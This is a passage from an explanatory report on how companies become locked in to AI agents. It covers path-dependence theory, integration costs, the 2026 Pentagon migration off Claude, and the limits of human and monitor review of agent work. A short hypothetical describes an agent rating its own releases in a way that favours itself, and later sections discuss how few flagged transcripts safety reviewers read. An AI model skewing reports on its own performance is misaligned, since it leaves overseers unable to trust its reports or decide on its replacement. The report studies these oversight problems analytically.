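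In the model, lock-in takes 49 choices on average, and most companies have fewer than 49 teams. If only twelve teams choose, once each, the chance of lock-in is about 8%. For lock-in to be likely, each adoption must have a stronger effect or the company must make many more choices, and both are possible. If each adoption adds 1.5 points, a lead of 3 is enough and lock-in takes nine choices on average. And a company that hands over work task by task makes many more choices than it has teams.

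Neither tool is better overall in the previous example, but a company can also lock itself into the worse one. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the 1989 article, describes a case in which returns grow at different rates. Suppose A is initially worth 3 points to every team and B is worth 0, but each adoption adds 0.5 to the value of A or 0.6 to the value of B. The first team takes A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and no team ever adopts B. The hundredth team gets a tool worth 52.5 points to it, but B would have been worth 59.4 if every team had taken it. A bonus of just over 3 points would have persuaded the first team to choose B, while the hundred-and-first would need more than 53.

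Tool B doesn't have to be an AI system. If A means the agent does the work and B means people do it, the same arithmetic describes how a company could lose the option of going back to people, even though it can still choose freely between vendors.

Some of Arthur's assumptions make lock-in look more likely than it is. In his model nobody revisits a choice or sets prices to win adopters, but in practice teams change tools and AI vendors compete on price. The bonus in his model also grows forever, though Arthur notes that two technologies can share the market if the gains from adoption level off. If the bonus in the first example stopped growing after five adoptions, at 2.5 points, it could never outweigh a 3-point preference. A company also has managers, who can tell a team which tool to use.

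### How a path forms inside an organisation

Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, adapted this reasoning to organisations, where people follow orders and habits as well as their own preferences. They define "path dependence" more narrowly than above. Because everything an organisation does has a history, they reserve the term for self-reinforcing processes that end in a pattern that is at least potentially inefficient.

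They describe three phases. In preformation, many courses are open, and some event, perhaps a small one or a deliberate strategy, sets off a self-reinforcing process. In formation, one pattern becomes dominant and gets steadily harder to reverse, though reversal is still possible. In lock-in, the pattern is fixed apart from minor variations. At the payments firm, month 0 belongs to preformation and months 6 to 21 look like formation. If the firm is locked in by month 24, the team can still change the refund limit or reword the agent's instructions, but it can no longer realistically go back to making releases by hand.

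The firm does well throughout the middle phase. Sydow and colleagues use this to distinguish path dependence from escalation of commitment, in which a project fails from the start and managers keep funding it to justify themselves. Good results in month 12 are therefore no evidence that the firm will be free to leave in month 24, and they may be driving the path dependence.

Sydow and colleagues name four effects by which a pattern can reinforce itself, and all four could operate at the payments firm.

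Coordination effects arise because a shared rule becomes more useful as more people follow it. The refund clerks, the engineers and the finance team all write their requests in the format the agent reads. A team that went back to working by hand would have to translate every request it sent or received, so each team that adopts the format gives the others another reason to keep using it.

Two practices are complementary when they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose the agent would save $200,000 a year on its own by making releases, and the reviewing model would save $50,000 on its own. Together they save $400,000, because the company needs both to make sixty releases a week. Removing the reviewing model would then cost $200,000 a year, four times what it would save on its own.

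Learning effects make the things people do most often easier. The engineers get better at instructing this particular agent, and its harness accumulates notes on two years of incidents. A rival agent or a new clerk would start without either advantage. Meanwhile, the engineers become less able to do the work by hand.

Adaptive expectations are the least visible of the four. People adopt a practice because they expect others to, and then their behaviour confirms the expectation. A new engineer who assumes nobody will need to make a release by hand next year doesn't learn how. A manager who believes people no longer catch faults gives them less time for review, so they catch fewer. Sydow and colleagues describe a similar spiral in which managers who expect staff to be lazy impose strict controls, which make the staff passive.

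Some of these effects are harder to undo than others. A manager can change a shared format by announcing a new one and a date, as long as people believe everyone else will switch. Learning is harder to reverse, because experience with one system transfers poorly to another. Sydow and colleagues think a company may have to subsidise the alternative until it catches up.

Lock-in may develop in a company even though a company, unlike a market, has a boss who can order changes. In support, *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2020) cites a computer simulation that Schreyögg published with two other colleagues in 2019. Orders from above determined the outcome at first, but the self-reinforcing process gradually overrode them. This is weak evidence, since the outcome depends on how strong the simulation's designers make each force.

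Their case study is more persuasive. A firm had come to recruit, price projects and schedule meetings around extra-long working hours, so shortening the hours would have meant changing all of those too. The payments firm would be in a similar position if it had promised its customers sixty releases a week and hired accordingly.

Sydow and colleagues call path dependence more the exception than the rule. Their 2009 article describes how the chipmaker Intel escaped it by moving away from memory chips, partly as a by-product of other decisions. Anyone who claims that a company is locked in has to show that a better alternative exists, that the company cannot pursue it, and that a self-reinforcing process is the reason. Two years of using the same agent is not enough evidence, because the company may simply like it.

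### Is lock-in an error?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis are the best-known critics of the idea. In an encyclopedia entry on FindLaw they point out that people are locked in to eating and breathing too, and that the term matters only if it means being stuck with something bad, or at least "a lock-out of something better". They divide path dependence into three degrees:

| Degree | What it claims | At the payments firm |
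|---|---|---|
| First | Early choices affect later ones, with no loss | The firm still uses its first agent, which is as good as any other |
| Second | The choice turned out worse, but nobody could have known | A better agent appeared in month 20, when moving had become too expensive |
| Third | The choice was worse, people could have known it, and they could have avoided it | The firm had a better course available, knew about it and did not take it |

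Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third degree as an error. They accept that the first two are common, but they think the third depends on implausible assumptions, because somebody can usually profit from fixing a known and fixable mistake. For example, the maker of a better tool can offer a discount or pay for the customer's move. They also dispute the famous examples. VHS tapes recorded for longer than Betamax tapes, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that buyers wanted this, although economists often cite the victory of VHS as a case of the inferior video format winning.

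Their argument is stronger inside one company than in a market. If the payments firm pays to switch, it receives the benefit itself, whereas in a market the people who would benefit may be strangers to each other. If switching costs more than it would ever bring in, staying is the right decision. On that view, the firm that kept the worse agent because moving cost $1.2 million made no mistake.

Paul David, the economic historian who made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of lock-in, replied that a process is path dependent if its outcome depends on the order of events, and that whether the outcome is efficient is a separate question. He also thought policymakers could usefully delay commitments that are hard to reverse until people know more about the consequences.

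In a 1983 paper, Arthur argues that technologies improve with use, so nobody can tell how good a neglected one would have become. He suggests that steam cars might have been preferable to petrol cars if they had been developed as much. In his model, adopters gain nothing from trying a promising but immature option, even if doing so would help later adopters. A company can have the same problem if no team gets credit for keeping the manual procedure working.

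The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Most lock-in to an AI system would probably be second-degree, because the firm could not have known better when it chose. Liebowitz and Margolis are right that this leaves nobody to blame, but a firm that cannot stop its agent in time is in the same danger whether or not anyone made a mistake. The size of the loss also depends on whose losses count, as Sydow and colleagues note about inefficiency in general. A handover can benefit the firm while harming the shoppers whose money the agent moves.

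As an example of third-degree lock-in to an AI system, suppose that in month 12 an engineer at the payments firm proposes spending $150,000 a year to keep two people in practice at making releases by hand. She estimates a 20% chance each year that the firm will have to stop using the agent. Stopping would cost $2 million without those people and $500,000 with them, so the expected saving is $300,000 a year, twice the cost of the proposal. The head of operations accepts her figures but refuses because the money would come out of the operations budget. In month 24 the vendor withdraws the agent, and the firm pays the $2 million.

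The dated memo identifies this as third-degree lock-in because it shows that the firm knew of a better course, could afford it, and refused it for a reason unrelated to the firm's overall interest. Without such a record, an outsider could not tell whether the $2 million loss came from bad judgement or bad luck. Companies rarely publish such memos, so a lack of documented cases would not show that third-degree lock-in is rare.

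### Electricity, accounting software, the cloud and the indispensable employee

Companies already depend on things they could hardly do without, and this usually causes no alarm. Three questions help distinguish ordinary dependence from lock-in: whether the company can predict how the thing will behave, whether there are substitutes, and whether it takes part in decisions about its own continued use.

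| | Predictable? | Substitutes? | Part in decisions about its own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes, within published limits | Other suppliers and a backup generator, but nothing replaces electricity itself | None |
| Company-wide accounting system | Mostly: the same entry gives the same result | Rival products, after a long migration | None, though the vendor's sales staff try |
| Cloud provider | Mostly, apart from outages and price changes | Several rivals, at considerable cost | None, though its sales staff try too |
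| Irreplaceable employee | Partly | Few at short notice | Yes: she argues, bargains and may resign |
| AI agent at the payments firm | Partly, and less so after a model update | Other agents; people, for as long as they can still do the work | Sometimes: it may write the reports that people rely on |

How heavily a company depends on something is a poor guide to how dangerous that dependence is. The payments firm would stop within hours without electricity, yet nobody there worries about losing operational control to the grid, because the supply does the same thing every day and anyone can switch off a machine without having to predict how the supply will respond.

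The accounting system is the purest case of a high switching cost. Leaving can take a year or more, so a company may well keep a product it dislikes. But its accountants can still check and correct entries, so the company is locked in without losing operational control. A cloud provider is similar, but it may also raise prices once a customer has settled in. Sydow and colleagues would want evidence that leaving gets harder over time before calling either case path dependence, because a high but steady switching cost is a different kind of rigidity.

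The closest comparison is an irreplaceable employee. Suppose only one engineer understands the payout software. She knows more than her manager, she can influence which projects go ahead, and her advice on whether to replace the software is also advice about her own job. Companies routinely survive this by asking her to write down what she knows, training an understudy and relying on her notice period. Her manager also knows roughly what she wants and can discount her advice accordingly.

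An agent's errors are harder to allow for than the engineer's, because they need not follow any interest that a manager would recognise. The engineer also works at human speed and in one place. Copies of the same model may handle refunds, releases and review at once, so one flaw could affect all three, including the checks meant to catch it. On the other hand, the firm can copy an agent's instructions and test a replacement on last month's claims before it switches, which it can't do with the engineer.

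### AI as a normal technology

The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for treating AI as an ordinary technology. Their definition of "normal" includes technologies with far-reaching effects, such as electricity and the internet.

They argue that new methods spread only as fast as organisations can change how they work. Factories took around four decades to get much benefit from electric motors, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. This slow pace leaves time to notice problems and build controls. They also argue that people can control a system without understanding everything it does. Engineers already manage complex systems with audits, limits on access, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and much human work may turn into this kind of supervision. Companies have a commercial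 reason to keep control, since a system that nobody can control is usually too unreliable to make money. One of their examples is self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records had to drop out.

On this view, the payments firm has only delegated some work. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, although their subject is catastrophe. They hold that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

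Much of this is convincing, and it refutes several common claims about AI lock-in. Several companies sell capable models, and switching between them may be easier than replacing an accounting system. Agents can also write much of the code needed for a move, which could lower switching costs. Unpredictability is a matter of degree, and a company can reduce the harm from it by limiting what an agent may do.

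The argument from slow adoption is weaker, at least for AI developers. A company that hands over work as fast as Anthropic did in 2026 doesn't have decades to build its controls. An ordinary payments firm probably has longer, but far less than the forty years factories had.

AI also differs from electricity because AI agents can help rebuild the processes they work in, whereas electric motors did not rearrange factories. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, treats this as the mark of a new phase of digitalisation, in which agents increasingly plan, write and check the software that later systems depend on. She argues that this creates new path dependencies and makes control over how software is made strategically important. That is plausible, but agents that can rebuild a process around themselves could also rebuild it around a competitor, so they could either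 increase or reduce lock-in.

The most defensible difference is that the agent takes part in decisions about its own use. This doesn't require the agent to have any intention of staying in place. Anthropic's use of its own models to rate their share of the work is a mild example. At the payments firm, the head of operations might ask the agent to compare its releases with those that engineers used to make by hand. If the agent counts every release that nobody reversed as a success, the comparison will favour the agent, because people reverse a release only when they notice a fault, and they now look at far fewer releases than they did in month 0.

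## How integration work makes an AI system hard to replace or remove

Replacing the payments firm's agent would take different work from removing it. A replacement from another vendor would need the same tools and permissions, instructions that suit it, and a trial on past claims. If the agent were removed, the staff taking over would need readable screens, written procedures, a night rota and enough practice to make a release without breaking anything. Much of the cost of either comes from integration work, meaning the connecting, adapting and reorganising that fits an AI system into a company's software and routines.

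A firm can make an AI system almost effortless to replace without making it any easier to remove. If its engineers send every request through a common interface, a layer of software with one fixed format for requests and answers, the firm can use any vendor's model behind that layer. Switching models may then only require changing a setting and rerunning the tests. But if the firm removes the AI without replacing it, a clerk may have to decide 400 refunds by hand the following Monday, and the interface doesn't make that work easier.

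### Instructions and tests tuned to one model

Teams tune an agent by adding one instruction at a time. When the payments firm's agent refunds a customer twice because two emails describe the same parcel, an engineer adds an instruction to look for duplicates. After two years the instructions run to several hundred lines, many of which correct for tendencies of one model. Another model may not have those tendencies, and it may apply "be careful with large refunds" more literally and send every claim over $100 to a person. Nobody can tell from the file which lines state the firm's policy and which only compensate for the old model, so the team has to find out by testing.

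The tests may be tuned to the current agent as well. If the engineers recorded what it did on 1,000 past claims and marked that as correct, a rival fails whenever it behaves differently, even when it is right. Tests that check whether the right customer got the right amount don't have this problem, but someone has to work out the right amount.

Vendors do some of the tuning too. Gabriel Chua, who works at OpenAI, says the company trains its Codex models for the Codex harness, as reported by the programmer Willison (2026). The harness is open source, so a company could use a competitor's model in it, but that model would not have had the same training.

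This integration work adds more to the difficulty of replacing the system than to the difficulty of removing it. The instructions are in English, so a new clerk could learn from them. Their several hundred lines about duplicates and lost parcels may be the best record of refund policy the firm has.

### Changes that nobody can make in isolation

The idea that machine learning makes software harder to change is older than today's agents. Technical debt is the later cost of moving fast in software. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on what they had seen at Google to argue that machine learning systems are especially prone to it, because the debt builds up between components, where it goes unnoticed.

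"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" describes a principle it calls "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its inputs together, so changing one input may change the weight the model gives to all the others. The paper discusses models trained on defined sets of input signals, but something similar can happen with an agent that reads instructions. Adding a paragraph about disputed card payments to its instructions may alter how it treats lost parcels.

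Making an agent more accurate can disrupt the work of people who have adjusted to its errors. Suppose the payments firm's agent gives each claim a fraud score, and the scores are too low, so that claims scored at 10% are fraudulent 30% of the time. The clerks have learned to hold any claim scored at 10% or above. A better agent scores those same claims correctly at 30%. If the clerks keep their old rule, they now also hold every claim with a true risk between 10% and 30%, and the queue grows. Sculley and colleagues describe the same problem when a model has adjusted to errors in an input signal and someone then silently corrects the signal.

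They also describe correction cascades, in which engineers train a second model to fix the output of a first. The payments firm has something close to this if it has tuned its reviewing model to the faults its releasing agent tends to make. A new releasing agent might make fewer faults, but ones that the reviewer misses. In the worst case, every change to either model makes the whole system worse, so the team stops improving them.

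The hardest links to deal with are those nobody recorded. Sculley and colleagues call systems that use a model's output in this way undeclared consumers. Suppose the agent writes a nightly summary of incidents and refunds. A finance analyst copies the refund total into her cash forecast, and a colleague in customer support builds a dashboard on the severity ratings. Neither tells the operations team. A replacement agent that renames "refunds paid" to "refunds issued" could break the forecast, though an engineer can fix that in minutes once she knows about it. Removing the agent ends the summary, so someone has to produce it by hand or every consumer has to find another source. The firm may learn how many consumers there are only by switching the agent off. Sculley and colleagues suggest restricting access to a model's output so that nobody can start using it unnoticed.

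"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" says a mature system might end up with at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% glue code, the software that moves data in and out of a general-purpose package. It warns that glue code tends to tie the system to one package's peculiarities, and it recommends putting packages behind a common interface so that they are easier to change. The paper reports engineers' experience and doesn't measure the cost of the problems it describes.

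### Code and documents arranged for agents

Companies can also rearrange their own work to suit the agent. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an extreme case at OpenAI, where a team of three engineers, later seven, spent five months building an internal product in which Codex wrote every line. The codebase reached about a million lines, including tests, documentation and tools. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long.

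While it works, Codex has access only to the repository, the project's shared store of files, so it can't use decisions that engineers make in a chat thread. The engineers therefore moved plans, decisions and design principles into the repository as text files, with an index of about 100 lines. Automatic checks reject code that breaks the architecture, and the engineers wrote the error messages as repair instructions for the agent. Sometimes they had Codex rewrite part of a public library, because it worked better with code it could inspect in full. Lopopolo calls the repository "optimized first for Codex's legibility", and the team accepts code that people find unattractive as long as it is correct, maintainable and legible to later agents.

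Much of this would make Codex easier to replace. Text files and automatic checks are not specific to one vendor, and a rival agent or a new engineer would find the reasons for most decisions in one place. Lopopolo compares the exercise to introducing a new teammate to the project.

Removing the agents would leave people in charge of a million lines of code that none of them wrote. They wouldn't need to read it all, since engineers who inherit old human-written code rarely do, but one full read would take seven engineers about 24 weeks, assuming 200 lines an hour and 30 hours a week. They would also have to take over the cleanup that agents do now. Before automating it, the team spent every Friday, a fifth of its working week, cleaning up poor agent-written code.

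Lopopolo cautions that other teams should not expect the same results without similar investment, and that nobody yet knows how coherent such a codebase will remain over several years. The product was also new, so the team had no earlier manual process to return to. An ordinary company starts with people doing the work and can keep their tools and procedures for a while.

### When the means of production belong to one vendor

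Schieferdecker uses the term "software production lock-in" for a company's dependence on one provider's AI to make and change its software. She distinguishes it from system lock-in, which ties a company's software to a particular platform, and infrastructure lock-in, which ties its computing to a particular provider. A company with software production lock-in may own its finished software and be able to run it anywhere. But it can't easily move its process for changing that software to another vendor, because its agent workflows, evaluation procedures, stored context and staff know-how all fit one vendor's AI.

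This kind of dependence is easy to underestimate, because little may go wrong on the first day. If the vendor withdraws its coding agent, the payments software still moves money that night. But when someone finds a security flaw and the software needs a new release, the team no longer has a practised way of producing one without the agent.

Schieferdecker proposes a concept but doesn't measure how common or costly it is. She draws on research into cloud computing, where proprietary interfaces and poor portability tie customers to a provider. Her remedies mostly address replacing a system rather than removing it. She defines sovereignty as the ability to choose among alternatives and switch when necessary, and a company could have that in full without employing anyone who can make a release without AI help.

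### How the removal cost grows

Links between functions help explain how removing the agent can take a lot of work even though each handover looks small. Suppose that restoring one function to people takes 4 person-weeks, for writing the procedure, training staff and running a trial, and that untangling each link between two functions takes 1 person-week. Refunds and incident response are linked, for instance, if the agent uses its own diagnosis of an outage to decide whom to repay. Without the agent, the engineers would need a way to pass their diagnosis to the refund clerks.

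If the agent runs n functions and every pair is linked, the removal cost in person-weeks is

4n + n(n − 1)/2

Taking back five functions with 10 links between them takes 20 + 10 = 30 person-weeks. Taking back twelve functions with 66 links takes 48 + 66 = 114 person-weeks, so 2.4 times as many functions require 3.8 times as much work. Ten people working full time would finish the first job in three weeks and the second in more than eleven.

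The first function the firm hands over adds 4 person-weeks to the work of removing the agent. The twelfth adds 15, because it is linked to the other eleven. A manager who judges the twelfth step by her experience of the first will badly underestimate how much work it adds. A gradual return to manual work also takes the most effort at the start. Taking back one function while the agent keeps the other eleven takes 15 person-weeks, and only the last one takes 4.

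The result depends on how many links there are:

| Links between functions | 5 functions | 12 functions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 30 | 114 | 3.8 times |
| One pair in five | 22 | 61 | 2.8 times |
| Each function linked to two others | 25 | 60 | 2.4 times |
| None | 20 | 48 | 2.4 times |

It is extreme to assume that every pair of functions is linked. If each function is linked to only two others, the cost rises in proportion to the number of functions, and the twelfth adds no more than the ones before it. If a constant share of all pairs is linked, even a small share, the cost still grows faster than the number of functions. Undeclared consumers make the true pattern of links hard to know in advance.

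Replacing the agent takes much less work than removing it if the new agent reads and writes the same formats, because the existing links still work and the firm only has to retune each function. At an assumed half a week per function, moving all twelve to another agent takes 6 person-weeks, compared with 114 for giving them back to people.

### Forced switches in 2026

Companies rarely publish what it cost them to leave an AI system, so the best evidence comes from forced departures. The largest began on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. News reports disagree about how long agencies had to comply. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* says most had to stop at once and the Pentagon had six months.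 Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* describes a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies. The order itself may be the cause of the disagreement, since Defense One's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that it both demanded an immediate end to all use and announced a six-month phase-out.

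Some agencies acted within days. Daily Sabah reports that by the following Monday the State Department had decided to run its staff chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 "for now". The same day, the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced that it and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were ending all use of Anthropic's products. A chatbot that answers questions has few links to other systems, so from the arithmetic above we would expect it to be replaced quickly.

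The Pentagon took more than seven months to stop using Claude, which was part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that the military uses to organise intelligence. Claude and other models helped analysts identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for their superiors, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, which relays BBC reporting. In March, Pentagon officials expected the replacement to take more than a month, heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* reported. The deadline was the end of August, but the migration was still under way on 11 September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The department confirmed only in October that it had stopped using Claude, and people familiar with the matter told the BBC that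 it had still been using it the week before.

Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems are not plug-and-play and can be hard to remove once integrated. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, which carries the BBC's report, also notes that the reason for the delay is unclear. Several causes have little to do with integration. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the order, and the military was using Claude in that campaign. Anthropic was also challenging its designation as a supply chain risk in court, so anyone who delayed might never have had to stop using Claude. That became less likely on 25 September, when an appeals court upheld the designation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. The website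 Parameter reports that some contractors deliberately moved slowly and used Claude to set up workflows before the deadline. The technical work alone therefore probably required less than seven months.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He has an interest in saying so, because Palantir sells the ability to change models. Parameter had earlier reported, on thin sourcing, that some staff had gone back to Excel for queries that Claude used to handle, and that Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven. Both accounts could be accurate if the disruption came early and was over by October.

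Either way, the Pentagon replaced one set of models with another. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* lists the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and models with public parameters, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. In the same interview, Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. With 40-hour weeks, that is 4,000 hours of labour against four. The order didn't require the military to return this work to people, and even if Sankar exaggerates tenfold, the military could not have done so within six months and kept the same pace.

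OpenAI's planned withdrawal of its models from the coding tool Cursor and the suspension of Claude Fable 5 after its launch both cut users off from particular models while rival models stay on the market. What users spend on switching is therefore some evidence of how hard an AI system is to replace, but very little evidence of how hard it is to remove altogether.

### Can agents make leaving cheap?

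These estimates assume that people do the untangling, but agents could do much of it. The best example is Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the programming language Zig and wanted to move to Rust, whose compiler rejects several kinds of memory error that kept causing crashes. The program had 535,496 lines. Sumner estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, working on nothing else. Claude did the rewrite in 11 days in May 2026, for about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents a line.

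Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and tried the method on three files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for reasons the translation was wrong, and another applied the fixes. The first full draft took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, and none of it compiled. Most of the remaining time went on getting it to compile and pass Bun's tests. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on every platform. He later counted 19 regressions, all since fixed. Most were in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In July Willison (2026) found signs in his copy of Claude Code that it was already running on the Rust version of Bun.

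Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that was not yet on sale. But the code and the tests are real, so the port is still strong evidence against treating old integration work as permanent. He writes that until very recently the choice of programming language was a "one-way decision" for a project like his. If agents can reverse that decision in 11 days, they can probably rewrite the glue code between a payments firm and its AI vendor.

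The port replaced a programming language, though, not the agent. The agent made the change, and the team never had to work without it. A firm whose vendor has just withdrawn its agent would need a second agent to help it leave the first. That is fine if the firm only wants a replacement, but if it wants to remove agents altogether, it would still have to learn to work without the second one. Sumner did take some care to preserve human control by having Claude keep the Rust close to the original Zig, so that his team could still maintain it.

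Bun also had an unusually good way to tell whether the rewrite worked. Its test suite makes more than a million checks, and because Sumner's team had written it in TypeScript, it worked unchanged on the Rust version. The payments firm has no comparable test for whether a customer's claim about a broken vase deserves a refund. It could run old claims through the new agent, but where nobody reviewed the old agent's decisions, a matching answer shows only that the two agents agree.

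Agents can still considerably reduce the work of removing them by documenting links and writing simpler software to replace themselves. Suppose they cut the time needed to untangle a link from 1 person-week to 0.1. Removing them from the twelve fully linked functions then takes about 55 person-weeks instead of 114. If six of the functions are also routine enough for ordinary scripts that each take 1 person-week to write and check, the total falls to about 37, a third of the original. Of that, 24 person-weeks go to the six functions that need human judgement, for which the firm has to find people who can do the work and give them time to practise.

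## Checking the work when output outgrows human review

A company can only decide whether to replace or remove its agent if somebody can tell how well the agent is working. That requires inspection, meaning that a person can form their own judgement of what the agent did and why, in time to act on it.

Logging an agent's actions doesn't mean anyone has checked them. Suppose the payments firm's agent approves 400 refunds at 2 a.m. after an outage. The log lists every customer, amount and time, but to check the refunds, an engineer has to work out before the evening payout whether the outage really double-charged those 400 people, whether the agent missed others, and why it chose the criteria it did.

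A signed approval is also weaker evidence of careful review than it looks. The head of operations may have given the same signature after two hours reading the log or ten seconds reading the agent's summary. The signature records her formal authority, but her real authority depends on what she understood. People can also inspect work without signing anything, as when an engineer watches the agent and stops it because she can see what it is about to do.

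### Ten reviewers and 600 changes

Suppose the payments firm grows until it has ten engineers who only review code changes. Reviewing a change properly takes about an hour, so each engineer can review eight a day and together they can review 80. While the firm makes 60 changes a day, they can review everything. If agents raise the number to 600, the same ten engineers can review 13% of them. Reviewing all 600 would take 75 engineers.

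The firm could keep reviewing every change by spending eight minutes on each instead of an hour. Its records would then look better than those of a firm that reviewed 13% of its changes carefully, but its engineers might well understand less of their own code.

If a single change opens a security hole, reviewers who read a random 13% of changes have a 13% chance of picking that one. If the agent makes the same mistake in 20 changes, they have a 94% chance of reading at least one of them. Reading a random sample carefully is therefore a decent way to learn an agent's habits but a poor way to catch its rare mistakes.

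The firm can improve on a random sample by reading the riskiest changes first. Some software projects seem to do this already. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, among projects that merge some changes without review, agents' changes to tests skipped review 69% of the time and their bug fixes only 25%. The rate hardly varied by type of change for human authors. The median project, however, skipped review close to 0% of the time.

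### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change at a real company, a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set the goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it enters the shared codebase. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

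| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

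People commented on more pull requests than before, because the volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the share with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%. But by the same rough arithmetic, the number without any human comment quadrupled, and the number that no person reviewed at all grew about ninefold.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that failed to merge rose from 9% to 15%. Either way, the merge rate is weak evidence of review quality, because a reviewer who approves everything also produces a high merge rate.

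Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are better evidence because they happen after the merge. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly. But people revert a change only when they notice something wrong with it, so the revert rate is roughly the share of faulty changes multiplied by the chance that somebody notices. The rate would be 1% whether 2% of changes were faulty and people noticed half of them, or 4% were faulty and people noticed a quarter.

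That second scenario is implausible for some faults. Customers complain about an outage even when the code was barely reviewed, so the flat revert rate is good evidence that obvious faults did not become more common. Less visible faults could have increased without changing the rate, such as a security hole that nobody has exploited yet, or code that works but that no one on the team could safely change. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality and that they cannot rule out other harms, which seems right.

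The data doesn't measure inspection directly, because a reviewer may read carefully for an hour and approve without comment, or comment only on a variable's name. To find out what reviewers would have caught, the company would have had to plant faults and count how many they found. Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge, which is some evidence that reviewers didn't simply trust the AI. Reviewers had less attention for everything, but they don't seem to have given AI-written code less than its share.

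Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. For the heaviest users of agents, the rate dropped below 30%, or to about 40% in repositories that were active throughout. This group's rate was only about 50% before coding agents came into use, so part of the gap predates them. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests merged faster than people's, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests that a person wrote with AI closed without an explicit review.

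### What safety reviewers read at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers produce far more agent activity than any of these organisations. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people at Anthropic review about 0.0001% of it, or less. They combine figures from the company's own disclosures. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, a transcript being the record of what an agent did in one session. The flags amount to one or two in every thousand transcripts, which implies a weekly total of

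100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million, or 100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million.

People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts a week, after AI systems have filtered and summarised them. That is one transcript in every one to two million.

The estimate counts only dedicated safety review on one platform, not engineers reading their own agents' work, so it doesn't mean that people at Anthropic look at only one session in a million. The inputs also come from separate documents, and Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* gives roughly 30 summaries a week instead of 50. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer from the company's reporting that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 internal coding sessions went on to further review. They also quote a developer's own warning that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

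These percentages are less worrying than they sound, because what people can learn from 50 transcripts hardly depends on whether they come from one million or 100 million, and Anthropic's reviewers start from cases that already look suspicious. The quality of the monitors that flag those cases matters more. Monitors miss some of what they should catch, and people can find out how much only by reading transcripts that no monitor flagged.

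If reviewers read n unflagged transcripts at random and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate of problems is below 3/n. With 300 transcripts the limit is 1%, which still allows for 500,000 bad sessions a week out of 50 million. To lower the limit to one in a million, they would have to read three million transcripts. Reviewers can therefore check the monitors' record on common problems, but for rare ones they mostly have to rely on the monitors.

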